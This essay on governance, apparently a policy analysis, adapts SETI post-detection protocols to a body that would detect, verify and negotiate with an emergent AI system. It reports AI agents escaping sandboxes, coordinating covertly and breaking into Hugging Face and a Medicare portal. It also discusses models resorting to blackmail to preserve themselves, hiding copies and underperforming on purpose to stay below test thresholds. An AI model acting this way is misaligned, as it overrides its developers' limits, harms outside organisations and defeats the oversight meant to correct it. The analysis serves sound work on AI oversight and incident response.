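In *Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI* (2016), John Gertz, a former chairman of the SETI Institute's board, argues that voluntary rules are wholly inadequate. He objects that no government recognises them as law and that neither China's government nor its SETI scientists had accepted them, although China had just built the world's largest single-dish radio telescope. He also doubts that they would be followed in the excitement of a real discovery. An intern who had never heard of the protocol could break the news online, he warns, and any dictator with a transmitter could then reply on behalf of humanity.

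Gertz's argument depends on a distinction between science and policy. Searching for a signal and confirming it are science, and he doesn't want anyone to regulate them. Decisions about what to publish and whether to answer affect everyone, so he thinks astronomers have no more right than anyone else to make them.

He therefore proposes amending the Outer Space Treaty to create a standing committee that reports to the UN Security Council. Its members would include experts in diplomacy, intelligence, emergency planning, linguistics and computer science. After a detection, it would manage confirmation, advise on whether and how to reply, and control the data. Linguists might receive the message without learning where it came from, while a few approved astronomers receive the coordinates. National laws would impose criminal penalties for breaking the rules.

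Gertz expects that states may refuse, so he lists fallbacks. The committee could answer to a coalition of the countries that own the relevant telescopes and transmitters, then to the American president, then to NASA's planetary protection office, and as a last resort to an international congress of experts. This makes the plan more practical, but each step down the list weakens the committee's claim to speak for humanity. An American agency, for example, would have no better standing with the Chinese government than the astronomers have now.

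Secrecy is the weakest part of the plan. Gertz wants to withhold the coordinates to prevent unauthorised replies, but he also wants many telescopes to confirm the signal, and they would all need the coordinates. He admits that hiding the coordinates would be difficult, at least in Western democracies.

The Academy has moved closer to his position on expertise. Its new sub-committee is to include specialists in law, ethics and the social sciences, but it can only assist and advise. Who should compose a reply also remains undecided. *SETI and Democracy* (2020) notes that no approach has universal support and discusses what sort of process people would accept as legitimate.

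### The UN's supposed ambassador to aliens

Mazlan Othman, the Malaysian astrophysicist who ran the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs and its staff of 27, denied a 2010 Sunday Times report that the UN was about to make her its first point of contact for aliens. An expert at the UK Space Agency had called her the nearest thing humanity had to a "take me to your leader" person, and the story had spread quickly. She sent her denial to the Guardian by email, adding that the job sounded "really cool". The journalist Joel Meares recounts that nobody seems to have asked her about the story before the Guardian did.

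Othman's office called the article "nonsense" and said it had no plans to change its mandate, according to an AFP report carried by SBS News, *UN denies 'point of contact' for aliens*. Othman then denied the story again at a press conference in New York. In footage listed in the United Nations' *UN / OUTER SPACE* (2010), she said that she was not the "Ambassador for Aliens" and would not become it.

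The United Nations' *Press Conference by Director of Office for Outer Space Affairs* (2010) summarises her other answers that day, which are more relevant to a contact body. Othman called the UN a natural place to discuss extraterrestrial life, but she did not know what her role would be if aliens made contact, because nobody had decided it. She said preparing was up to the member states. The UN's space committee had discussed the subject for a year in 1977, and she said nobody had raised it since. This is hard to reconcile with the two declarations the committee received in 2000, unless it did not discuss them.

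So a discoverer who follows the Academy's rules will notify the Secretary-General. When Othman spoke, the Secretary-General had no agreed procedure for what to do next. The Academy says it will lodge the new declaration with the UN, but that does not oblige anyone there to write a procedure.

### How well the rules fit an AI

The most obvious difference is that an AI in a data centre can answer in seconds. In *Protocol for Contact with Extraterrestrial Equipment*, the Harvard astronomer Loeb (2021) points out that even the nearest star system is 4.4 light years away, so a message and its answer would take about a decade or more. Governments could hold the consultations the Academy asks for, fail to agree and start again without noticeably lengthening the exchange.

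Loeb describes a case much closer to AI. Alien equipment might already be inside the Solar System, perhaps with an artificial intelligence on board, and people could talk to it with hardly any delay. He argues that the UN should write a new protocol for this case before anyone needs it. People would first observe the object passively, then weigh the risks and benefits of different ways of engaging with it. But he expects that they will have to decide in real time, since nobody can forecast how the object will behave. He rules out leaving the decision to a small team of researchers but doesn't name anyone else who could make it fast enough.

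Contact with an AI raises the same problem, and consultation can solve it only if it happens in advance. Governments would have to agree before the first message arrived on what a negotiator may say in the first hour, and perhaps on what she may never offer. The Academy took about four years to revise its principles, even though nobody was waiting for an answer.

The ban on replying would have to change for AI. Leaving a signal from a star unanswered does very little harm, but if an escaped AI locked the patient records of a chain of hospitals and sent a request to talk, patients might die while people stayed silent and the General Assembly debated. A ban would also be hard to define for a model that was still in service and exchanging messages with thousands of customers when it made its first demand. A better rule for AI would allow people to acknowledge a message and ask questions, but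 forbid them to promise anything until someone with authority takes over. Who that should be and how the system would recognise them depend on the authorised channel.

The astronomers' rule of openness only partly suits a superintelligence. The 2026 declaration calls for a full public report once the discoverers have confirmed a detection. Distant aliens would not learn of the announcement for years, but an AI with internet access could read it as soon as the public did, and it would be warned if engineers were still searching for its hidden copies. Releasing all the data might also mean releasing the model itself or the security flaw it had used. Yet permanent secrecy would leave other countries guessing what a developer or its government was discussing with the machine. A sensible rule would be to inform the authorities and affected states at once, and the public as soon as doing so no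 longer helps the system escape.

Ownership changes the incentives for reporting. Nobody owns an alien civilisation, and an astronomer who discovers one becomes famous by announcing it. The Academy can therefore rely partly on self-interest, and even offers discoverers the privilege of making the first announcement. A company that loses control of its AI can expect lawsuits, angry customers and regulatory scrutiny, so it has a strong incentive to describe the event as a software fault. Voluntary reporting might work tolerably well among astronomers, but it is much less likely to work among frontier developers.

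But ownership also makes binding rules easier to enforce. A developer's offices, bank accounts and data centres fall under some government's laws, so the state can require the developer to report and punish it if it doesn't. For AI, the duty to inform national authorities, which the Academy dropped in 2010, should probably come first. Gertz's proposed treaty would also be easier to apply to AI, because governments can identify the few companies that build the most capable models more easily than they can predict which astronomer will notice an anomaly.

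Ownership law could interfere with contact. Gertz asks who would own an alien probe that landed on Earth, and whether people should treat it as a machine or give it the immunity of an ambassador. The ownership question is simpler for an AI, because the developer presumably owns the hardware. But the developer could then delete the model partway through a negotiation, unless its government had taken away that right. If the system had copied itself onto other companies' machines, each company could delete the copies it hosted.

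The third difference is that AI has learned from human writing. Gertz thinks people might need many years to decode an alien message, if they could decode it at all, and notes how poorly they understand the way dolphins and squid communicate. An AI would write in fluent English or Mandarin, so its message would need no translation but would be easier to misjudge. A model trained on a century of science fiction can produce a moving demand for freedom because a user asked it to play a captive robot. Before treating such a demand as first contact, investigators would need to find out what had prompted it and whether the system acts on it unprompted. A sender can also hide its aims behind clear language, a danger Loeb illustrates with the Trojan Horse.

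Verification therefore matters at least as much for AI as for a signal from space, but it would have to work differently. Any suitable observatory can look for a signal without the discoverer's permission, whereas outsiders can examine a model in a private data centre only if the developer lets them in. Even then, as METR found at Anthropic, the company may keep the most informative evidence out of the published report. Independent inspectors would need a right of access in advance. They would also need to finish their checks within hours, while the Academy allows for a "lengthy process".

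The Academy's practical rules are easier to copy. It asks discoverers to preserve the original evidence in tamper-proof records and to label speculation as such, and an AI developer could adopt both rules now. The 1989 idea of a current list of experts who have agreed to help would also suit AI, with security engineers and hostage negotiators in place of radio astronomers. Such a group is harder to maintain than to form. The 2010 declaration included a Post-Detection Task Group, but in 2025 Garrett and colleagues wrote of "the reconstitution" of a dedicated sub-committee, which suggests that the earlier group had lapsed. A contact body could also wait years for its first case, so it would need regular exercises to keep its members involved.

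## Recognising an emergent system and reporting it

A contact body can do nothing until someone tells it that a system has appeared. Before that, someone has to notice strange activity, confirm that an AI is responsible and trace the AI to a developer. Once informed, the body has to decide whether to act. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show how long this process can take.

Neither incident involved a superintelligence. In both, agents running internally at OpenAI broke into another organisation's computers while working on an assigned task, and they made no demands. A superintelligence would presumably be harder to notice, although people might act faster once they understood what it was.

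### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack grew out of a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which agents must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. But the sandboxes could fetch software packages through a service called Artifactory, and the agents found ways to use it to reach the internet and leave one another messages. An unreleased research model did most of the damage.

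The first signs appeared two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent left a note on Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file, and by 26 May an agent had reached the internet. One OpenAI team noticed this kind of behaviour in late May, but the people who led the security response in July did not know how much it mattered. When the agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory on 4 July, engineers removed the exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

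On 11 July, agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got from one compromised process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days and published an account of it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly identifies the attacker as an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know which model the agents ran on or who had started them. The company had also reported the intrusion to the police.

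Verification was fairly quick because Hugging Face used its own AI agents, which analysed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours rather than the usual days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. A contact body would need a model like this, tested and ready before an emergency. It would also be unwise to examine the evidence with a copy of the system under investigation.

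Attribution took longer because each company had only part of the evidence. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to its own misbehaving agents, but at first nothing connected them with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that it had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection the next day.

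The public learned of the attack five days after the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI recognised the agents as its own after nine days. That was 55 days after an agent first reached the internet on 26 May. OpenAI says its current monitoring, in which AI reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitors were not running on these tests at the time, and the estimate may be too favourable because OpenAI had since improved them with hindsight from this incident.

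The agents were skilled hackers but poor strategists. They got in each other's way, and most kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the hidden answer. They wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found it, so the whole attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI concludes that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence."

The agents also came close to emailing a human. One proposed sending "ONE polite email" to a dataset's owner to ask for access, and invited the others to consent or veto. Another rejected the idea. The email would have been a request for test data, not first contact, but its recipient would not have known what had written it or whom to tell.

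### The break-in at Medicare's statistics portal

The Australian case was less dramatic and took far longer to come out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. Early on 19 June in Canberra (still 18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government institute, so it hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

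Nobody in Australia noticed the break-in. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past training and test runs, and had recorded it internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company told the Australian government 29 days later, at 2.42 am on 10 September, in an email to an address where the public can report security flaws.

Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, 92 days after the break-in. Eighty-three of those days had passed before OpenAI's email.

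The slow response is easier to understand given how little damage the agent did. OpenAI reported that the agent had read program files and settings and created a small test file, but found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Services Australia therefore rated the impact as low. Security reports are normally sorted this way, but it is the wrong way to look for an emergent system. If an AI breaks into a government server that nobody told it to attack, that is evidence of how it behaves, even if the files are unimportant. A contact body would need reports sorted by what the AI did as well as by the harm it caused.

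Informal contacts did not help either. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman in early September, about a week before the email arrived, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI had known of the break-in for weeks by then, though Altman may not have. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he was deeply disappointed by the delay and that the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the agent.

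Governments, like companies, have reasons to keep quiet. Before the news came out, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the break-in without mutual consent. A government may have good reasons for this, such as fixing the flaw first. But a contact body that heard only from governments would then have to wait until both parties were ready.

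### What a contact body would have known

If a contact body had existed in 2026 and had relied on what companies and governments chose to publish, it would have learned of events long after they happened.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the body would have known |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent reached the internet from an OpenAI sandbox | Nothing |
| 19 June | An agent broke into the Medicare portal | Nothing |
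| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face published its account | AI agents of unknown origin had attacked a company |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack | Still no culprit |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced the link | The developer, and roughly what its agents had done |
| 12 August | OpenAI had the Medicare break-in on record | Nothing about Medicare |
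| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report | The full story of Hugging Face, including the signs missed in May |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | Nothing about Medicare |
| 24 September | Albanese spoke publicly | The Medicare break-in, 97 days after it happened |

The body's most difficult period would have been from 16 to 21 July, when it would have had good evidence of an autonomous attacker, possibly still active, without knowing which company could switch it off. It could have asked every frontier developer whether any of its agents were missing. OpenAI could not have answered correctly before 20 July, though its engineers might have looked sooner if asked.

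The body would also have had to assess other incidents. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that on 20 July OpenAI described a separate case in which a pre-release model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic. In one of them, a model planted malicious code in a software repository and also tried to get at money it was not authorised to use. The newsletter predicts that AI's abilities will outpace computer security for years, so such reports will probably become more common.

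Even a cooperative company discloses information only when it is ready. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but had set no date. The report came out a month later and was unusually detailed. A month is reasonable for a careful investigation, but a contact body would need rough facts within hours and would have to accept that some would be wrong.

### Choosing a trigger

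A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that activates the contact body. Truby's emergency plan also relies on such conditions. A trigger can fail by going off when nothing important has happened, or by not going off when something has. Terms such as "warning shot" are far too loose to serve as triggers. In *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*, Lovely lists events that people have already called warning shots, including a hostile Microsoft chatbot, AI's breakthroughs in mathematics and experiments in which models resorted to blackmail to preserve themselves. A body that had mobilised for each of these would have lost its credibility before the Hugging Face incident.

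A capability threshold would involve the body when tests showed that a model could do certain dangerous things. It can give warning before anything goes wrong, but most alarms would be false, because a very capable model can still follow instructions. OpenAI's Astra-class models, which the company says may have critical cyber abilities, could already meet the threshold.

A size threshold can also miss a dangerous model. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. But OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, a difference that a size threshold would not have captured.

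*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites a clearer rule from an international group of scientists, that no AI may improve itself without explicit human approval. Inspectors could check whether somebody had given approval, but a developer could satisfy the rule too easily by approving a year of automated research in advance.

Another weakness of tests is that models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack reasoned openly about how the test would score them, and this reasoning kept them attacking after they had the answer. Results also depend on the setting. When OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold, so a reassuring result in one setting is weak evidence about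 another. The Hugging Face agents guessed wrong about their test, but a superintelligence probably would not. A more capable system that wanted to stay below a threshold could work out what the testers were measuring and do badly on purpose.

Unauthorised action is a better trigger for detecting loss of control. It would have applied to both incidents, and to the unapproved internet access in May. But agents break small rules all the time. OpenAI says that most of the cheating it sees consists of simple shortcuts, such as finding answers on a public website. If each of these counted, the body would receive too many reports to handle. A narrower rule, covering only agents that enter another organisation's systems without permission, would exclude most of these minor cases. However, it would have missed the early warning in May, and it would miss a system that schemed only inside its developer's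 own network.

Resistance to shutdown sounds more serious, and an AI that copies itself to avoid deletion clearly deserves attention, but people would disagree about what counts as resistance. The agents rebuilt their message board after OpenAI's engineers had wiped it, which looks like resistance, but they apparently wanted answers to their test, not survival. This trigger also tends to come late, since a system has no need to resist until someone tries to stop it. A system that had already hidden copies of itself elsewhere could let its makers switch off the original without resisting.

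A direct demand is the trigger that best fits a contact body's purpose, but it would have missed everything that happened in 2026. It would also produce many false alarms, such as chatbots playing captive robots and teenagers writing ransom notes in the name of an AI. Each one would need the verification described above, which might have to be done before a deadline set by the sender.

No single trigger is reliable enough to identify an emergent system. Suppose developers' monitors flag 10,000 serious anomalies in a year, and one of them is an emergent system that somebody ought to talk to. A trigger that goes off wrongly in only 1% of the other cases still produces about 100 false alarms. These numbers are invented, but real cases will be so rare that false alarms will outnumber them under almost any assumptions.

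The body can tolerate false alarms if it separates investigation from negotiation. If an AI agent enters an outside system without authorisation, the developer could be required to notify the body at once and let its inspectors in. Negotiators would join only if the agent had made a demand, resisted shutdown or answered a message, and only after inspectors had checked whether a human prankster or a prompt explained its behaviour. A false alarm during the investigation would take up a few days of inspectors' time, whereas one after negotiators joined could lead governments to announce first contact with a chatbot that was role-playing.

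Somebody must also decide what to do while the facts are unclear. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A contact body could apply the same principle by assembling its team automatically unless the developer quickly explains what happened, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has the evidence. It would be reckless to send a message by the same default because, unlike assembling a team, making a promise can't be reversed.

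*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) proposes practice drills for an international AI consortium that would have detection, an alarm and a means of halting development. Regulators would time how long it took to stop a training run or withdraw a model from use. The Medicare case also suggests a cheaper drill, in which someone sends a mock report to the official address at 2.42 in the morning and times how long it takes to reach a person with authority to act.

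### Legal duties to report

No Australian law required OpenAI to report the break-in sooner, and the agent had apparently not broken any Australian law. Some other places do set deadlines. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying voluntary code of practice allows 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. California's 2025 law on frontier AI allows 15 days from the discovery of a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

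These laws focus on serious harm, so they might not cover an agent that read some program files. The reports go to authorities in Brussels, California or New York. Those officials could pass a warning to Canberra, but the deadlines do not guarantee that they would.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a much stricter system, in which a frontier developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could coordinate emergency containment. The most useful part is the definition of an incident, which covers any event that weakens a claim in the developer's national security case, a written argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat.

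In the Medicare case, the 24-hour rule would have produced a report by about 13 August, four weeks before the actual email but still 55 days after the break-in. Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew that anything had happened, which no reporting deadline can shorten.

The rule might have made a far greater difference to the Hugging Face attack. A developer would surely have claimed in its case for safety that agents in sealed sandboxes could not reach the internet. A team saw them do so in late May, which disproved that claim, so a report would have been due more than six weeks before the attack. This assumes that the company counts as knowing whatever one of its teams knows. If the reporting period starts only when senior managers understand the problem, the report might not have been due until 19 or 20 July.

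A duty to report also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents, because they only have to report the ones they find. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because it went back through old runs, and the discovery led to a diplomatic row. Developers should therefore also be required to monitor their agents, and perhaps be treated more leniently if they report incidents promptly.

Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents. In November 2026 the government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator able to impose significant penalties on companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that followed the breach. One recommendation is to consider requiring reports within fixed periods, according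 to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which cites The Guardian. The requirement could cover misbehaving models as well as cyberattacks by autonomous agents. Head Topics adds that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, but that the length of the reporting period is still unclear.

The Romanian article *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both told Australia's parliament they support such a duty. This is encouraging, though a duty is easy to support before anyone has set the deadline.

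### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body that would do part of this work. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the signatories include Hinton and Bengio. The body would set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep an eventually public registry of significant security incidents. The scientists also want developers to keep frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and argue that voluntary commitments are not enough.

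This body could take over many of the steps that lead up to contact, although it would not talk to an AI itself and would cover only cyber-capable systems. With a shared registry, investigators could compare a victim's evidence with developers' records, which is how Hugging Face and OpenAI eventually solved their case. The comparison would have to happen within hours of an incident, so companies would need to file confidential first reports long before the registry published anything.

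The best-known dissenter is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. He did not sign the letter, and has argued that the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes their letter as calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that stronger sandboxes could have prevented. If so, ordinary security work would prevent many of the escapes that a contact body might otherwise have to investigate. The remaining escapes might be more alarming, since they would involve systems that had beaten good defences.

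No government appears to have replied formally to the letter. Four days before its publication, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. Two days before publication, the Trump administration lifted its block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, which gives one foreign government a better chance of spotting a dangerous system before its release. The following month, Australia announced plans for a national regulator. The United States and China could warn each other through the incident channel they agreed on in September, but it does not oblige either of them to tell anyone else.

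## Who speaks to the system, and through what channel

Once inspectors confirm that a message came from a superintelligence, the developer, its government and rival governments may all want to answer. Truby's plan, as the Centre for International Law describes it, would have them leave the reply to a single authorised channel.

### Why a single channel

The main argument for a single body is that it would have more bargaining power. If the system wanted to keep running on ten thousand chips for a year, a single body could offer it a month, with conditions, and wait. If three governments could each make an offer, each would have to guess what the other two would offer, and the system could hold an auction. It could do this without lying, just by forwarding the best offer so far. Even a cautious government could join the bidding, reasoning that if somebody is going to host the system, its own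 country would be a safer host than its rivals.

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. A government that believes this will be tempted to reply to the system privately.

Separate conversations also give the system more people to try to persuade, and it would need to succeed with only one team. Suppose, for illustration, that each team talking to it has a 5% chance of being persuaded to do something its superiors have forbidden. With twenty independent teams, the chance that at least one does so is about 64%.

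The drawback of a single channel is that the system could win over the one team allowed to talk to it, and nobody else would have a separate conversation to compare. States could reduce this risk by letting several governments read the exchange as it happens while only one team writes.

### What the channel needs

The body first needs a way to reach the system. If the system runs in a developer's data centre, every message passes through the developer's machines, and the developer could delay it, edit it or answer first. The system would have reason to suspect such interference. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that credible negotiation with AIs may be difficult because humans control so much of what the AIs see.

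Outside access has a partial precedent. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems, according to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*. Someone with that access might be able to check that messages arrive unaltered. But Anthropic made the commitment on its own, and the evaluators examine models rather than represent anyone. A contact body would need a legal right to connect its own terminal in every country with a large data centre.

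The system also has to be able to tell the envoys from impostors. The research organisation Forethought explains why this is hard in *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026). Developers test models in large numbers of invented situations, customers can pretend to be company staff, and no law forbids defrauding an AI. A model that receives a generous offer may reasonably assume it is in another test.

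Forethought suggests that developers reserve a pair of markers, called honesty tags, for statements they promise not to falsify. A company would train its models to recognise the tags and tell them from close imitations. It would remove the tags from everything users type, so that only a few designated administrators could send them. It would also log every authorised use, and a compliance officer would review the log and publish a quarterly report. The company could still test some models on false tagged statements, but only after training them to expect this.

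A contact body could have its own tags. The draft already has companies filter out one another's tags, and they could filter out the body's too. But developers would have to build the tags into their models before anyone knew which model would need them. The filter also works only where the developer controls what goes into the model, so anyone running a stolen copy could type the tags and pose as the body.

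For a system outside its developer's control, digital signatures would work better. The body would publish one key years in advance and keep a matching key secret. It would sign each message with the secret key, and anyone with the published key, including the system, could check who had signed the message and whether the text had changed. The body could split the secret key among officials in several countries, so that no one could sign a message by stealing one part or persuading one official.

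A signature proves who sent a message but not that the message is true. A developer that controls everything a model sees could also show it a forged key. Forgery would be harder if the real key had appeared on thousands of web pages in the model's training data. Forethought makes a similar argument for adopting honesty policies early, since a capable model may be able to distinguish years of genuine public discussion from an invented record.

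People also need proof of who is writing to them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household's AI agents getting into a defence contractor's network. The agent that authorised the connection identifies itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent" and gives a build number, but nobody admits to running it. Any program can give a false name, so the envoys could ask for proof of control. If the system says it has locked a hospital's records, they could ask it to unlock a particular file at a particular minute. A human hacker could pass the same test, so inspectors would still have to establish that an AI was responsible.

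The channel also needs a record that neither side can secretly alter. A developer could reset the model between sessions, leaving the system with no memory of what the envoys had told it. A shared record would let the system check what they had said, and would let other governments see whether the envoys had exceeded their instructions.

The rule on who may answer should be short enough to fit on a card beside the engineer on night duty. She acknowledges the message, asks whether there is a deadline, and calls the body. Nobody else at the company replies, including the chief executive. The body would need deputies on call at all hours, because the system could write at any time.

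### Which copy is the counterpart

A model may be running as thousands of copies, and the copy that answers today may have no record of yesterday's conversation. An envoy to the system may therefore not be able to assume that she is dealing with the same party each time, as an ambassador to a government usually can.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) examines four candidates for what counts as an individual AI, which the philosopher David Chalmers has discussed. The first is the model, an abstract function defined by the network's structure and weights (the numbers set in training). The second is a physical instance, a copy running on particular hardware. The third is a virtual instance, a copy that carries on one conversation, whichever chips it runs on. The fourth is a thread, a series of virtual instances that carry on the same conversation in turn, for example when a company switches a chat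 to a different model partway through.

All four are awkward to negotiate with. The model doesn't change during a conversation, so it can't remember an agreement, and its copies can behave very differently in different contexts. The same hardware may be serving many unrelated users. A virtual instance may stop existing when the conversation ends. *Where is the Mind?* favours virtual instances over threads, which implies that if the developer swapped the model during the talks, the envoys would face a new party with the old one's notes. On the thread view, they would still be talking to the same individual.

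A contact body would have to know which copies would keep to an agreement, even if it left this dispute to philosophers. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law should sort AIs by their goals. Their example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to everything Betty does. The law should treat the twins as two agents if they have separate interests and as one if they have the same interests.

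By the same test, a thousand copies that all want one outcome can send any one of them to speak for the rest. If each copy wants above all to preserve itself, the envoys face a thousand parties, and a promise from one is little evidence of what the others will do. The envoys could find out which situation they face by asking several copies the same questions separately. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got in each other's way, so they would probably have given inconsistent answers. Disagreement could help the human side, because the envoys could offer better terms to a copy that revealed where the others were hiding. A single channel is supposed to prevent the AI from using the same tactic on humans.

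Arbel and colleagues would leave AIs to do much of the sorting of AIs into groups with shared goals. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", which people own and AIs run. An AI would need the corporation's digital certificate to sign contracts or spend money on its behalf. An AI manager that shared the certificate carelessly could lose everything to an AI with different goals, so it would have a strong incentive to share it only with AIs whose goals matched its own.

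A contact body could adopt the certificate by asking the system to choose a key and treating only messages signed with that key as official. The system's copies would then have to decide which of them could use it. The rest of the scheme doesn't suit first contact because it requires human owners, whom a system acting on its own behalf would not have, and relies on badly run corporations going bankrupt over time. Copies without the key also might not obey a signed message.

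The copy in the talks could also change, because a developer could retrain it or the system could retrain itself. Inspectors with access to the weights could compute a digital fingerprint of them before each session and compare it with the last one. This would reveal any change to the weights, but not changes to the system's instructions or memories. Forethought wants a company that has deceived a model to keep the prompts and context as well as the weights, so that people can later deal with the AI in the state in which it made its decision. A contact body should keep the same material for every session.

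### Whether the system would persuade the envoys

The envoys would spend hours reading arguments from a system that may argue better than any human. Today's AI already does so in some settings. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

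In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a persuader, usually for about 15 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The researchers compared each change in rating with that of a control group, who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

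| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
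| Professional fundraisers | 19 | The topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching helped them less than the researchers had expected. Their deficit against the AI in the same experiment fell from 6.0 points to 4.1, but their own improvement was too small to rule out chance. Of the people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

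In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a fundraiser from a firm that had collected for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

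The study compared AI with humans as persuaders, and the people they tried to persuade were paid survey participants who had no orders to resist and little to lose by agreeing. It therefore doesn't show that a superintelligence could talk a trained envoy into disobeying instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced negotiators might persuade better than the people they tested, but nobody tested how well negotiators resist persuasion. None of the AI models was superintelligent, either. A superintelligence might write sentences that are each more persuasive, as well as writing more of them, and it could add bribes and threats.

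A game from 2002 more closely resembles an envoy's situation, though it is much weaker evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, played an AI locked in a box and persuaded its guard, by text chat, to let him out. He has never published the conversation, so outsiders can't judge how he did it. The Spectator mentions the game when discussing the book he wrote with Nate Soares, which argues that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first and might have to manipulate them.

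### Protecting the envoys

Hackenburg and colleagues tested a measure that a contact body could copy. They made the AI write messages of roughly 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before sending each one, matching the debaters' averages. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Envoys could impose similar limits, and if the system refused, they could read only the first 50 words of each message.

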